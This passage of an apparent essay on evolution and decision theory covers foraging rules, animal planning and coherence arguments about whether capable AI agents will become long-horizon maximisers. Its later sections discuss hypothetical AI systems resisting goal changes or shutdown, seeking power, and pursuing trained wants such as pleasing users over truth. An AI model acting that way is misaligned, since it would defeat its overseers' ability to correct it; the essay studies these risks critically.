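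Q = (1 − p)^[(H − v)dᵛ].

Suppose only one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, and the creature can see three moves ahead and survive 100 moves without food. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, and the creature's chance of starving is about 6 in 100,000. On average it sees food after ten or eleven moves and reaches it three moves later, which leaves most of its time for other things.

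The creature's chance of starving depends heavily on how far it can see. If it could see only two moves ahead, the chance would be about 38%. Halving its energy reserves to 50 moves instead would raise the chance to just under 1%. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, which describes a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision matters where food is rare, as does moving fairly directly rather than wandering back and forth.

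A real animal also needs water, warmth and a mate. Simon's creature can meet these needs by looking for whatever it is shortest of. As long as it has time to meet them all, it never has to decide how much water a meal is worth, so it can do without a utility function that combines its needs. Simon called this satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough.

But selection favours the creatures that leave the most offspring, and staying alive may not be enough. Simon's creature has about a 6% chance of starving over 1,000 meals. A rival that could see four moves ahead would almost never starve, so its better eyesight could lower that risk by at most about 6 percentage points. If the extra eyesight and brain tissue reduced its survival or reproduction by more than that, for example because it had to eat more, the simpler creature would win. For a creature that could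 see only two moves ahead, the benefit of seeing one more would outweigh almost any such disadvantage. Simon's calculation shows that looking ahead can help a great deal, but that the benefits can run out quickly.

The food in the model is also scattered at random, so there is no pattern to learn. Where the same trees fruit every autumn, a creature that remembers them and arrives on time would have a large advantage over one that wanders.

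### When the quick reward is the right one

Unlike Simon's creature, laboratory animals often have to choose between a quick meal and a bigger, later one. They tend to take the quick one, even when the later one is twice as large. Biologists usually explain this by saying that animals discount the future. *Impulsiveness without discounting* (Stephens, Kerr and Fernández-Juricic, 2004) proposes instead that animals follow short-sighted rules because these rules bring in the most food over the long run in the situations animals normally face.

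Take a jay that flies from bush to bush. At each bush it finds two seeds after 5 seconds, and it could find two more by searching for another 15. Should it stay for them or fly on? A short-sighted jay looks only as far as its next food and does whatever gets that food at the fastest rate:

| Flight between bushes | Rate of next food if it stays | Rate of next food if it leaves | Long-run rate if it always stays | Long-run rate if it always leaves |
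|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8 seeds a minute | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 seconds | 8 seeds a minute | 12 | 9.6 | 12 |

A jay that follows the rule stays when the bushes are far apart and leaves when they are close together. Both choices also give it more food in the long run.

This isn't a coincidence. Let T be the flight time, and suppose the jay has G₁ seeds after t₁ seconds at a bush and would have G₂ in total after t₂. The short-sighted rule is to stay if

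(G₂ − G₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > G₁/(T + t₁).

To maximise its food over the long run, the jay should stay if

G₂/(T + t₂) > G₁/(T + t₁).

The two conditions always agree. A jay that stays gets G₁ seeds in the first T + t₁ seconds and the remaining seeds in the last t₂ − t₁ seconds, so its overall rate is an average of its rates in the two periods. This average is higher than the first rate only if the second rate is higher than the first, just as a student's average rises only if her next mark is above it.

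Stephens and colleagues argue that the short-sighted comparison is also easier to make. In the first row of the table, the jay has to tell 8 seeds a minute from 3.4. A jay that worked out long-run rates would have to tell 4.8 from 3.4, which a noisy brain would get wrong more often. The short-sighted rule can therefore beat a far-sighted one even if both animals want the same thing.

### Why the same rule fails in the laboratory

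In the standard laboratory test, the jay chooses between two seeds after 5 seconds and four seeds after 20. If its next choice comes 30 seconds after it has eaten, the amounts and times are the same as for the distant bushes, so waiting for four seeds is still best. But using the same rule, the jay now compares two seeds in 5 seconds (24 a minute) with four in 20 seconds (12 a minute), and takes the two. It gets about 206 seeds an hour, while waiting would get it 288.

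Both kinds of choice recur, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. At the bush, the jay already has the first two seeds when it decides, and if it leaves, it must fly again before it can eat again. A rule that counts only the time until the next food therefore includes that flight. In the laboratory, the 30-second wait comes after the food whichever option the jay chooses, so the same rule leaves it out.

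*Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment in which Stephens and Anderson tested this with blue jays. They gave the birds both the foraging and the standard version of the choice, with matching times and amounts, and varied the wait between trials. When the small reward came after 5 seconds, a longer wait between trials made the jays choose the larger reward more often in the foraging version, as the rule predicts. In the standard version, a longer wait made them choose it less often. The rule can't explain this, because it implies that the wait should have made no difference.

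Animals may also misunderstand the laboratory task. Experimenters usually add a delay after the smaller reward so that animals can't speed up the experiment by choosing it. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, suggest that monkeys don't understand this delay, in which case the task may not measure discounting.

Rats, however, show a similar bias when they forage, so the unnatural setting can't be the whole explanation. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, had eight rats press a lever for sugar water. Each drink was smaller than the last, and a rat could leave at any time and wait for a fresh lever. The rats sensibly stayed longer when the wait for a new lever was longer, but they stayed too long in every test, by about three drinks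 in one of them. They also gave up on a lever sooner when a 3-second delay came before each drink instead of after it, although each round took 15 seconds either way. The formula for present bias, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards, best explained their behaviour in both the foraging and the intertemporal choice tasks.

A short-sighted rule would also make a rat stay too long at a lever that runs down gradually. In one test, the first drink was 90 microlitres and each later drink was 8 microlitres smaller than the one before. Each drink took 10 seconds, and so did moving to a new lever. A rat would do best to leave after four drinks. If it compared only its next drink with the first one at a new lever, allowing for the time to move, it would leave after six. Even then, it would get only about 4% less sugar water than by leaving after four.

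Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, show that an animal could even maximise its long-run intake and still appear to discount the future hyperbolically. Return to the jay that waits 30 seconds between choices. Four seeds after 20 seconds give it four seeds every 50 seconds. If it could have V seeds immediately instead, it would do equally well when V/30 = 4/50, so V is 2.4. If nothing else is available during the wait, a reward A after a delay D is worth

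V = A/(1 + D/w),

where w is the wait between choices. This is the formula that Godoy's team fitted to the Tsimane' choices, with k equal to 1/w. The delay matters to the jay only because it postpones the next choice. Sutlief and colleagues suspect that real animals go wrong by giving too little weight to the time they spend outside the option they are considering. A jay that treated the 30-second wait as 5 seconds would take the two seeds.

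On this account, the average Tsimane' participant chose as if a new offer would arrive a week after each payment. But the date of the researchers' next visit didn't depend on what people chose, so taking the money early didn't bring the next offer sooner. If people were following a rule that works well for gathering food, they were using it where it didn't apply.

Short-sighted rules work less well for most decisions that matter for long-range goals, because those decisions are rarely repeated and their rewards come late. A jay visits hundreds of bushes and soon finds out what each one holds, but a person may choose a career only once. An apprentice who earns almost nothing for five years would leave in the first week if she compared only her next meal with the next meal she could get elsewhere.

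### A population between two peaks

A different argument starts from uncertainty about the future. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated 500 agents along a line that represents time. The agents begin at a point that used to be favourable. Two new fitness peaks then appear ahead of them, one near and one further away. An agent is more likely to survive and reproduce if it is closer to a peak and if that peak is higher. Offspring appear close to their parents, with small random differences, and the population can't shift backwards.

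Villmoare and colleagues ran each simulation for 5,000 generations. They moved the far peak further away and raised it until the population passed the near peak and reached the far one. When the far peak was twice as far away as the near one, it had to be 1.5 to 2.5 times as high. When it was three or four times as far away, it had to be up to 20 times as high, the greatest height they tried.

They then made the far peak uncertain in two ways. In one version its height varied, like the value of stored food that may spoil. In the other it was sometimes missing, like food that a thief has taken. The table shows how far away the peak could be, on average, for the population still to reach it, as a multiple of the distance to the near peak:

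| Uncertainty (0 to 1) | Height varies | Sometimes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Villmoare and colleagues conclude that any uncertainty makes it extremely unlikely that an organism will choose the delayed reward. This overstates their results. When only the height varied, even an uncertainty of 0.9 made little difference to how far the population could get. The program became too slow to test distances greater than 4.0, so that figure is not a true limit.

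A bigger problem is that no agent in the simulation chooses anything. Each lives and dies where it was born, so the population reaches the far peak only if generation after generation survives on the poor ground between the peaks. By contrast, an animal that gives up a meal today for a bigger one tomorrow goes hungry for a day, without its descendants having to go hungry too.

If a bird hides seeds in October and eating them in January helps it survive the winter, it will have more chicks in spring. Selection will therefore favour hiding seeds, despite the three-month delay. The simulation would be relevant if the habit had to evolve through stages that did more harm than good, such as hiding seeds without being able to find them again. It helps show which far-sighted habits selection may fail to produce, but it is very little evidence of how far ahead a creature can look once it has the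 brain to do so.

Villmoare and colleagues accept that selection can act over long periods, since some cicadas spend 17 years underground before they breed. But they argue that development inside a body is predictable, while the outside world is chaotic. They cite weather forecasts, which are reliable for a few weeks at most. They infer that early humans could seldom have predicted their circumstances any further ahead, and probably gained little by investing in the future.

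That inference doesn't follow, because distant events aren't always harder to predict than near ones. A forager can't know whether it will rain in three weeks, but she can be sure that the dry season will come, that her baby will be walking in two years, and that she will be weaker at seventy. Long-range goals usually depend on facts like these.

### Animals that prepare for later

Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the mountains of western North America, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and lives on them through the winter and into spring. Selection can clearly favour behaviour that helps an animal months later, but this doesn't show that the bird imagines winter. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt found that squirrels raised alone in bare cages tried to bury nuts in the solid floor. Their burying was an adaptation, and they might have done it without any idea that they would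 be hungry later.

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued in 1997 that only humans can picture their own future and prepare for needs they don't yet feel. They built on Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler's hypothesis that other animals act only on their current needs. If this is right, an ape that isn't thirsty won't carry water for tomorrow.

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can act for a future need they do not feel now. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues at Cambridge challenged it in 2007 with western scrub-jays, which hide food. Over several days, the birds learned that they would spend some mornings in a compartment with breakfast and others in one without. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them pine nuts to hide, and the jays put about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast. In another experiment, jays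 that had just eaten their fill of one food still hid it if they were going to want it when they came back. The hypothesis rules out this behaviour, although the experiments involved only a few birds.

Apes and ravens can also keep tools for later. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool out of a test room and brought it back an hour later to get food. Two of the animals also did so after a night's sleep. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens would choose a stone that opened a box of food, even when they had to wait up to 17 hours to use it. They often chose the stone even when they could have had a smaller piece of food immediately.

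Suddendorf and other critics replied that the ravens had already learned that the stone led to food, so they may have chosen it because they had come to value the stone itself. The biologist Johan Lind showed in a computer simulation that ordinary learning by association could produce much the same choices. The jays are harder to explain this way because they had never hidden food in those compartments before. But a simpler tendency to hide food wherever they had been hungry could account for the first experiment. To rule out such explanations, researchers would need to show that animals can prepare for many different needs in unfamiliar situations.

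Whoever is right, these experiments all involve delays of about a day or less, and nothing suggests that a jay or an ape has a goal years ahead. People differ from other animals much more clearly over decades, when they may save for a pension, than over minutes. In 2007 Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered chimpanzees and people a choice between two pieces of food immediately and six after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited 72% of the time and the people only 19%.

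### Childhood as a long investment

Chimpanzees find most of their own food soon after they are weaned, at about age five. In the foraging societies that Hillard Kaplan and colleagues compared in 2000, people typically ate more than they produced until their late teens, and men kept improving as hunters for many years after that. In 2020 Jeremy Koster and colleagues combined records from 40 places and found that hunting skill usually peaked between the ages of 30 and 35, well after men had reached full strength.

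Such a long period of dependence is worthwhile only if later years count for a lot, so a species that could not benefit from events more than a few weeks away would never have evolved a childhood like ours. Suppose a child needs one unit of food a year from her family until she is 18, and then produces a steady surplus until she is 60. At a discount rate of 2%, a surplus of about three quarters of a unit a year makes up for the food she was given. At 10% the yearly surplus would have to be about five units, and at 20% about 36.

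It is less clear that children need those years to learn. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested this in 2002 by comparing Hadza who had spent years at boarding school with others who had stayed in the bush. The two groups did about equally well at digging up tubers and shooting arrows at a target, despite very different amounts of practice. Perhaps hunting, which also requires tracking and knowledge of animals, takes longer to learn than archery. Or perhaps children grow slowly for some other reason, such as the need to feed a large brain. In either case, the benefits of growing slowly take decades to arrive, so past conditions must have been stable enough for them to outweigh the delay.

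Childhood is good evidence that selection can favour patience, but like the albatross's late breeding, it is weaker evidence of long-range goals, because children don't choose to take 18 years to grow up.

A long childhood does make some long-range goals more useful. If skills take many years to acquire and last for decades, a girl who wants to become a healer, or an uncle who wants his nephew to become a good hunter, can benefit from choosing that goal early. They don't need to predict much. The girl can be fairly sure that people will still get ill in thirty years, even if she doesn't know who they will be or where she will live.

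### Goals without detailed plans

Selection can therefore favour behaviour with distant rewards, but there is a stronger case against detailed long-range planning. Suppose a woman's plan has ten steps that must succeed in sequence, each with a 90% chance. The whole plan has only about a 35% chance of success. If she has to work out all ten steps before she starts, most of her effort will probably be wasted.

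Now suppose she keeps the same goal but plans only one step at a time. If a step fails, she looks for another way to complete it, which also has a 90% chance of working. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, so she has about a 90% chance of reaching the goal. The goal is as distant as before, but she no longer has to predict how she will get there. This is close to how Bratman's couple plan their move to Lyon.

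People can pursue a distant goal largely by following simple rules. An emigrant who wants a house in his home village can send back a tenth of his wages every month without calculating whether that month's money would be better spent on himself. He can look for the best-paid job he can find each season and still have the house after twenty years. He needs the distant goal mainly to choose the rule and to notice when it has stopped working, for example because his brother has been spending the money.

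Even then, a goal can take more effort than it is worth. A forager who spent years preparing for a position that disappeared when her group split up would have done better to think only about the next season. Long-range goals are most useful when the result is valuable, the conditions it depends on are stable, and the person can change her methods along the way. Where conditions change too quickly for that, or good opportunities keep coming back, Simon's forager would probably do about as well as a long-range planner and have more time to rest.

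## Does the human example show what artificial agents will be like?

People have built cities and split the atom without maximising utility over their whole lives. Some researchers expect very capable artificial agents to behave like maximisers, and think this would make them dangerous. The human example seems to count against that expectation, but people got their wants and their patience from natural selection, and companies are building artificial agents very differently.

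### The argument from human intelligence

The argument has three steps:

1. People are generally intelligent, meaning that they can learn to do very different things well, from farming to algebra.
2. People are not long-horizon maximisers.
3. So an agent can be generally intelligent without being a long-horizon maximiser.

Both premises hold up well. The second survives even if most experimental anomalies are mistakes, because someone who regularly fails to work out which choices would maximise her lifetime utility isn't maximising it. A critic could still find some utility function that fits everything people do, but such a function exists for any behaviour, so by that standard the claim about artificial agents would rule out no behaviour either.

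People show that an intelligent agent can exist without being a long-horizon utility maximiser, but not that artificial agents will be like them. Birds prove that flight doesn't require a propeller, but an engineer in 1900 who expected aircraft to flap their wings would have been wrong. People are a single case, so we can't estimate from them how many kinds of intelligent agent would be maximisers. An agent far more capable than any person might also easily do calculations that are too hard for people. We could infer more about machines from the human case if whatever stops people from maximising would also stop machines.

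The argument is also compatible with long-range goals. People are often inconsistent and often fail to plan their whole lives, but many work for decades towards something they care about. An artificial agent could be dangerous without maximising anything if it held to a distant goal as stubbornly as a revolutionary in prison.

People also differ from maximisers in letting their goals change, which matters for safety. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why a maximiser would resist this. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing it to want fewer, because there would then probably be fewer paperclips. People often accept changes to their goals and sometimes seek them out. Some couples have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they care about.

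### The money pump

The main opposing argument is that agents will come closer to maximising expected utility as they become more capable. An agent whose preferences break the axioms can end up paying money and getting nothing in return. A capable agent will avoid such losses, so it will come to satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it will then choose as if it were maximising expected utility. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this coherence argument to AI in 2007. Yudkowsky later developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

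Suppose a company lets a program choose its warehouse. The program prefers warehouse A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than $100. It starts with A.

| Offer | Warehouse after the swap | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in return for A and $100 | C | $100 |
| B in return for C and $100 | B | $200 |
| A in return for B and $100 | A | $300 |

The program accepts every swap as an improvement, but after three swaps it has the warehouse it began with, the company has lost $300, and the broker can start again.

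Preferences like these can arise from components that are each consistent. Suppose the program has three components that vote on each swap. The first ranks the warehouses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

If the program knew all three offers in advance, it could escape. It would foresee that accepting B at the second step would lead it to accept A at the third, and it prefers keeping C to having A and paying another $200. So it would take C for $100 and stop. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter test in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which requires the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

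Cyclic preferences fail this test too. Suppose the program has no warehouse yet, and the broker tells it about three stages:

- At the first stage, it can take A for $100 or wait.
- At the second stage, it can take B for free or wait.
- At the third stage, it can take A or C for free.

The program works backwards from the third stage, where it would choose C. At the second stage it would therefore take B, which it prefers to C. So at the first stage it is choosing between A for $100 and B for free. It prefers A to B by more than $100, so it pays, although it could have had A for free by waiting.

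Present bias can also lead to losses. Suppose the man from the earlier example, who multiplies the value of all later benefits by an extra 0.8, is owed $500 in a year. He would pay up to $26 today to swap this for $550 in two years. A year later, when the $500 would have been due, he would pay up to $73 to swap back. If a trader charges him $20 each time, he gets the $500 he was already owed and is $40 poorer. He could avoid this by predicting that he would change his mind, but an agent with a steady discount rate wouldn't need to predict this because its preference wouldn't change.

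An agent can avoid such reversals with any constant discount rate, however high. A program that halved the weight of a benefit for each hour of delay would never reverse a plan merely because time had passed, so no trader could exploit it through such reversals. Even if the coherence argument succeeds, the agent it predicts might care about nothing beyond the next few hours. To predict a long-horizon maximiser, a defender of the argument also needs a reason to expect a low discount rate.

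### Options an agent can't compare

Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) distinguishes two ways of having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each will choose whichever pot gains another dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might have no preference, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no utility function can represent them.

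A money pump can exploit these agents too. Suppose an artificial agent with the same gap owns the egg. It might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either. It would then have its original egg and a dollar less.

But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He shows that an agent following this rule is safe from every money pump for completeness. It also never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

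The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A simpler rule would be to swap only for something strictly better, which also avoids the loss but can miss a gain. If someone offered the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

A defender of the coherence argument can reply that an agent following Thornley's rule behaves more and more as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped the egg for the album and refused the egg minus a dollar, its choices fit a utility function that values the album at least as much as the egg. That may be all the argument needs, since it is about how agents act. But the function depends on which offers came first. An identical agent that began with the album might swap it for the egg, refuse the album minus a dollar, and behave as if the egg were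 worth at least as much as the album, so nobody could have predicted both agents' choices from a utility function they already shared.

Thornley also examined the theorems that writers on AI cite in support of the argument, and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem rules out policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

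Some commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems are real and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. This is partly a dispute about what to call a coherence theorem, since both sides can accept the mathematics. They also disagree about whether a very capable agent would have preferential gaps, which a theorem that assumes completeness can't settle.

The philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate the axiom of continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.001% risk or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets some safety for each penny.

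### Would a capable system avoid every sure loss?

Defenders expect developers to remove such weaknesses. Developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, drop the ones that do badly, and probably use AI to improve the rest. If sure losses make a system less competent, these efforts should make such losses rarer.

Bales accepts that agents would face some pressure of this kind, but thinks it would leave them well short of perfect consistency. An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone knows about its preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. People usually cheat others in simpler ways, such as lying to them or knowing more about the stock market. An AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still fall for a false invoice, so a developer might do better to spend the effort on teaching it to spot fraud.

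Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation. Calculating expected utility quickly becomes impossible, even for a fast computer, as descriptions of the world get more detailed. A system that always chose as if it had done the calculation would somehow have to solve the same problem. It could use cruder descriptions or approximate the answer, but it would then make some inconsistent choices.

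An AI system might even have a reason to preserve its own inconsistencies. If the warehouse program were designing its successor, it could remove the circle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the program prefers C to A, so by the program's current preferences, the successor would waste money whenever it paid to get A instead of C.

Human institutions often tolerate such weaknesses. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circle as in the warehouse example. Presumably the losses are rare, or voting has advantages that outweigh them.

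Bales also mentions a suggestion that more intelligent creatures may be less consistent. According to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, many animals fit the axioms more closely than people do, perhaps because people notice more about the context of a choice and have more complicated preferences. The comparison is shaky because animal experiments usually involve simple choices about food, and the rats and jays in foraging experiments also made systematic errors.

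Bales concludes that the argument fails as stated but supports a weaker claim, that pressure to avoid losses will probably bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that they meet often and in which someone is likely to exploit them. Tarsney is also sceptical that training will remove all sure losses. He assumes expected utility maximisation in his own analysis of power-seeking, but calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption".

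### From consistent choices to goals in the world

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still not pursue anything in the world. A chatbot that answers every question with "no" maximises a utility function that rewards saying "no". Its choices are consistent, but it wouldn't gather resources or resist being switched off. People who worry about artificial maximisers have in mind something more like a system that tries to maximise a factory's output and will remove whatever gets in the way.

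AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any behaviour can be coherent, but argues that agents that become more coherent will probably also become more goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar view against Shah. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

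The warehouse program shows how this could happen. Suppose it cares about keeping the company's costs down as well as which warehouse it has. When it notices that it has paid $300 and gained nothing, it has a reason to drop its preference for C over A, because doing so will save money. The chatbot has no such reason to change, because saying "no" doesn't harm anything it cares about. So the pressure to change depends on the agent already caring about results.

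Defenders can also appeal to training. If developers grade a system on what it achieves, a program that wastes resources going in circles will score badly, and training will change it. No developer would reward going in circles, even though a utility function could in principle. This reply is convincing for systems that developers train on results. But then the reason to expect goals is that developers reward results, and the theorem about consistent preferences adds very little. Shah accepts this, and has written that he thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but that the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

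### Which evolutionary reasons carry over?

If training matters more than the axioms, it may not make systems as short-sighted as natural selection made creatures, because several of the evolutionary reasons for short-sightedness have no clear counterpart in a machine.

Mortality is the most obvious one. A creature that waited could die with fewer offspring, but training doesn't reward AI systems for having offspring. Developers do replace old models with new ones, and a system that expected this might hurry. But if it wanted a reservoir to be full in thirty years, expecting to be shut down before then would give it no reason to care less about the reservoir.

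Developers can even choose the discount rate. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, the system usually learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, much like Samuelson's formula. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. A step could last a second or a day, so the same factor could halve a reward's weight over about a minute or over more than two months.

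Rogers's argument about parents and children doesn't carry over to artificial agents either. It was already doubtful for people, and it relies on children sharing only half of a parent's genes, while copies of a model are identical. Shared disasters also don't matter, because training doesn't select a system by its number of descendants.

A creature has only a few births to learn from, and their number depends partly on chance, which helps explain why people want food and status as well as children. A developer who wants to reward a final result has far more data. If a task takes an hour, 1,000 copies of a system can produce 24,000 graded attempts in a day. The developer can also correct a badly chosen reward within weeks, which natural selection can't do. But data is scarcer for longer tasks, since 1,000 copies would need a year to make 1,000 attempts at a year-long task.

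The world's unpredictability limits machines as well as people. If each step of a plan has a 90% chance of success, the plan is more likely to succeed than fail only if it has six steps or fewer. At 99%, it can have up to 68. A system that made fewer mistakes could therefore follow much longer plans than a person. But better information helps much less where small errors grow quickly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week.

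Machines also need resources to plan. A planner that considers ten options at each step has ten billion possible ten-step plans. Computers can search far more of them than people can, and a program can plan for an hour without needing food, but someone has to pay for the computation. Like Simon's forager, the system will reach a point where looking further ahead isn't worth the resources it takes.

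Simple rules will also remain good enough for many jobs. A system that answers thousands of short customer questions is much like the jay that visits hundreds of bushes. Each job is brief and another soon follows, so whatever works best for the next few minutes usually works best overall. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that runs a building project for two years.

### Pressures with no human counterpart

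Developers have a strong commercial reason to build systems that can finish long projects for other people, whereas nobody designed humans to do this and natural selection never rewarded our foraging ancestors for it. Tarsney notes that systems able to carry out complex plans on their own could replace human workers, which would make them enormously valuable. A customer will pay more for a program that can build and maintain an accounting system than for one that can write a single formula. Developers who want such customers will train their systems on longer tasks and keep the methods that work best.

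A system can be good at long tasks without having long-range goals of its own. A builder may plan a house two years ahead and coordinate dozens of suppliers, but not care what happens to it after the owners move in. Similarly, a system that spends a month on a project at a user's request needs to plan a month ahead. It doesn't need to want anything beyond the end of the project, or to start another one when nobody has asked.

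The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for systems of this kind. He argued this shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, in a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems will develop strange motives that lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith agrees that a powerful system that cared about the distant future and had slightly wrong values could be disastrous. But he thinks developers can mostly avoid giving systems such motives, and could instead train them to follow instructions and to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, whatever the results of those actions.

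The proposal is attractive because a system can refuse to lie without having exactly the right view of how the world should be in 2100. But the refusal has to hold in situations that were not in the system's training. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with some long-term motives might look for harmful plans that its rules don't quite forbid. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives to refuse chances to take power. Still, he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work. Commercial pressure could also undermine the proposal. If customers want a system to keep a business profitable for ten years, a developer may decide that the system should care about the result.

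A developer would struggle to train a system directly to care about something thirty years away, because each result would take thirty years to arrive. She could reward plans that experts judge to be good, but the system might then learn to write plans that impress experts. If a system does acquire such a distant goal, it may have extended what it learned on shorter tasks or picked up the goal from human writing, which contains many examples of people planning for their grandchildren.

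### Is natural selection a good analogy for training?

Natural selection and AI training both keep changes that do well on some measure. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses this similarity as a warning. Selection favoured apes that passed on more genes, but the humans who evolved from them do not aim to pass on genes. They eat because they are hungry, and when they became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms. Soares fears that AI systems could likewise do well in training and then pursue something else when they become more capable.

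Commenters on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) disagreed even about its claim that people don't maximise fitness. One said she knew people who based all their major decisions on how many children they would have and how well those children would do. She thought birth control had arrived too quickly for selection to catch up. Another pointed out that such people are a small minority. A third observed that a woman who wanted to maximise her descendants could store her eggs and pay other women to carry the children. This might give her hundreds or thousands of children, yet hardly anyone seems to want it.

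Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, accepts that most people don't aim at fitness but thinks Soares uses the wrong measure of success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he proposes judging selection by how many copies of human genes exist. By this measure people are an enormous success, since they outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. He argues that if intelligence tended to make creatures abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out. He concludes that selection kept human behaviour close enough to its target, even if most individuals never thought about that target.

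A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whether or not the species grows. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but the gene reduces everyone's number of surviving offspring as it spreads, by 20% once everyone carries it. If each individual had one surviving offspring before the gene appeared, each will then have 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the population will shrink by 12% every generation even though selection favoured the gene.

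Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that people count as a success on any reasonable measure. The commenter's objection seems stronger insofar as most selection happens within species. A measure of success is also too easy to choose after seeing the result, because any process succeeds if we define its target as whatever it produced.

Even if we accept Cannell's measure, it offers limited comfort to developers. A developer who trains a system to be honest cares whether the system is honest, and wouldn't be satisfied to learn that the system had become extremely common.

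The writer Kaj Sotala raises a different objection, that fitness was never the target. He imagines a breeder who wants lighter moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version, and lets the paler moths breed more often. In the next generation the light version makes up 67.5% of copies. We could calculate a fitness of 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the dark one, but the breeder was trying to produce light moths, not fitness, and the numbers only measure how strongly he favoured them.

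Natural selection works in the same way, except that the traits it favours keep changing. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths spread because birds found them harder to see, and when the air became cleaner, light moths returned. Sotala argues that people still mostly want what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex, children, and the company and protection of other people. Even limiting family size isn't new, because foragers had smaller families than farmers long before modern contraception. A developer can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects an AI system to be more likely than people to keep doing what it was selected to do.

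Sotala is right that there is nothing puzzling about people not wanting fitness itself, but the danger Soares describes remains. A desire can outlast the conditions that made it useful, as the taste for sugar has. If a developer rewards answers that users like, the system may keep trying to please users even when the truth would serve them better. Developers also change what they reward between stages of training, so their target may be less steady than Sotala assumes.

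Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who commented on Soares's post, points out that natural selection could change only people's genes, which shape how they learn, while people form their values during their own lives. Training, by contrast, usually adjusts an AI system's network directly, through many small changes that improve its score. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it. Carlsmith adds that AI systems learn what words such as "honesty" mean from human writing early in training, so later training can build on those concepts.

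James Payor replied to Pope that training is nearly as blind as natural selection, because it keeps whatever small changes raise the score. The result may be a muddle of habits instead of one clear goal. He also thinks our ancestors had ideas fairly close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and that some people still value these things. If so, having the right concept makes a creature more likely to value it above everything else, but doesn't guarantee it.

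The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect a trained system to have several wants that don't quite match what its developers intended. But we can't infer from it how far into the future those wants would extend, because selection gave people both a craving for sugar, which they can satisfy in minutes, and a love of their children, which can shape their plans for decades.

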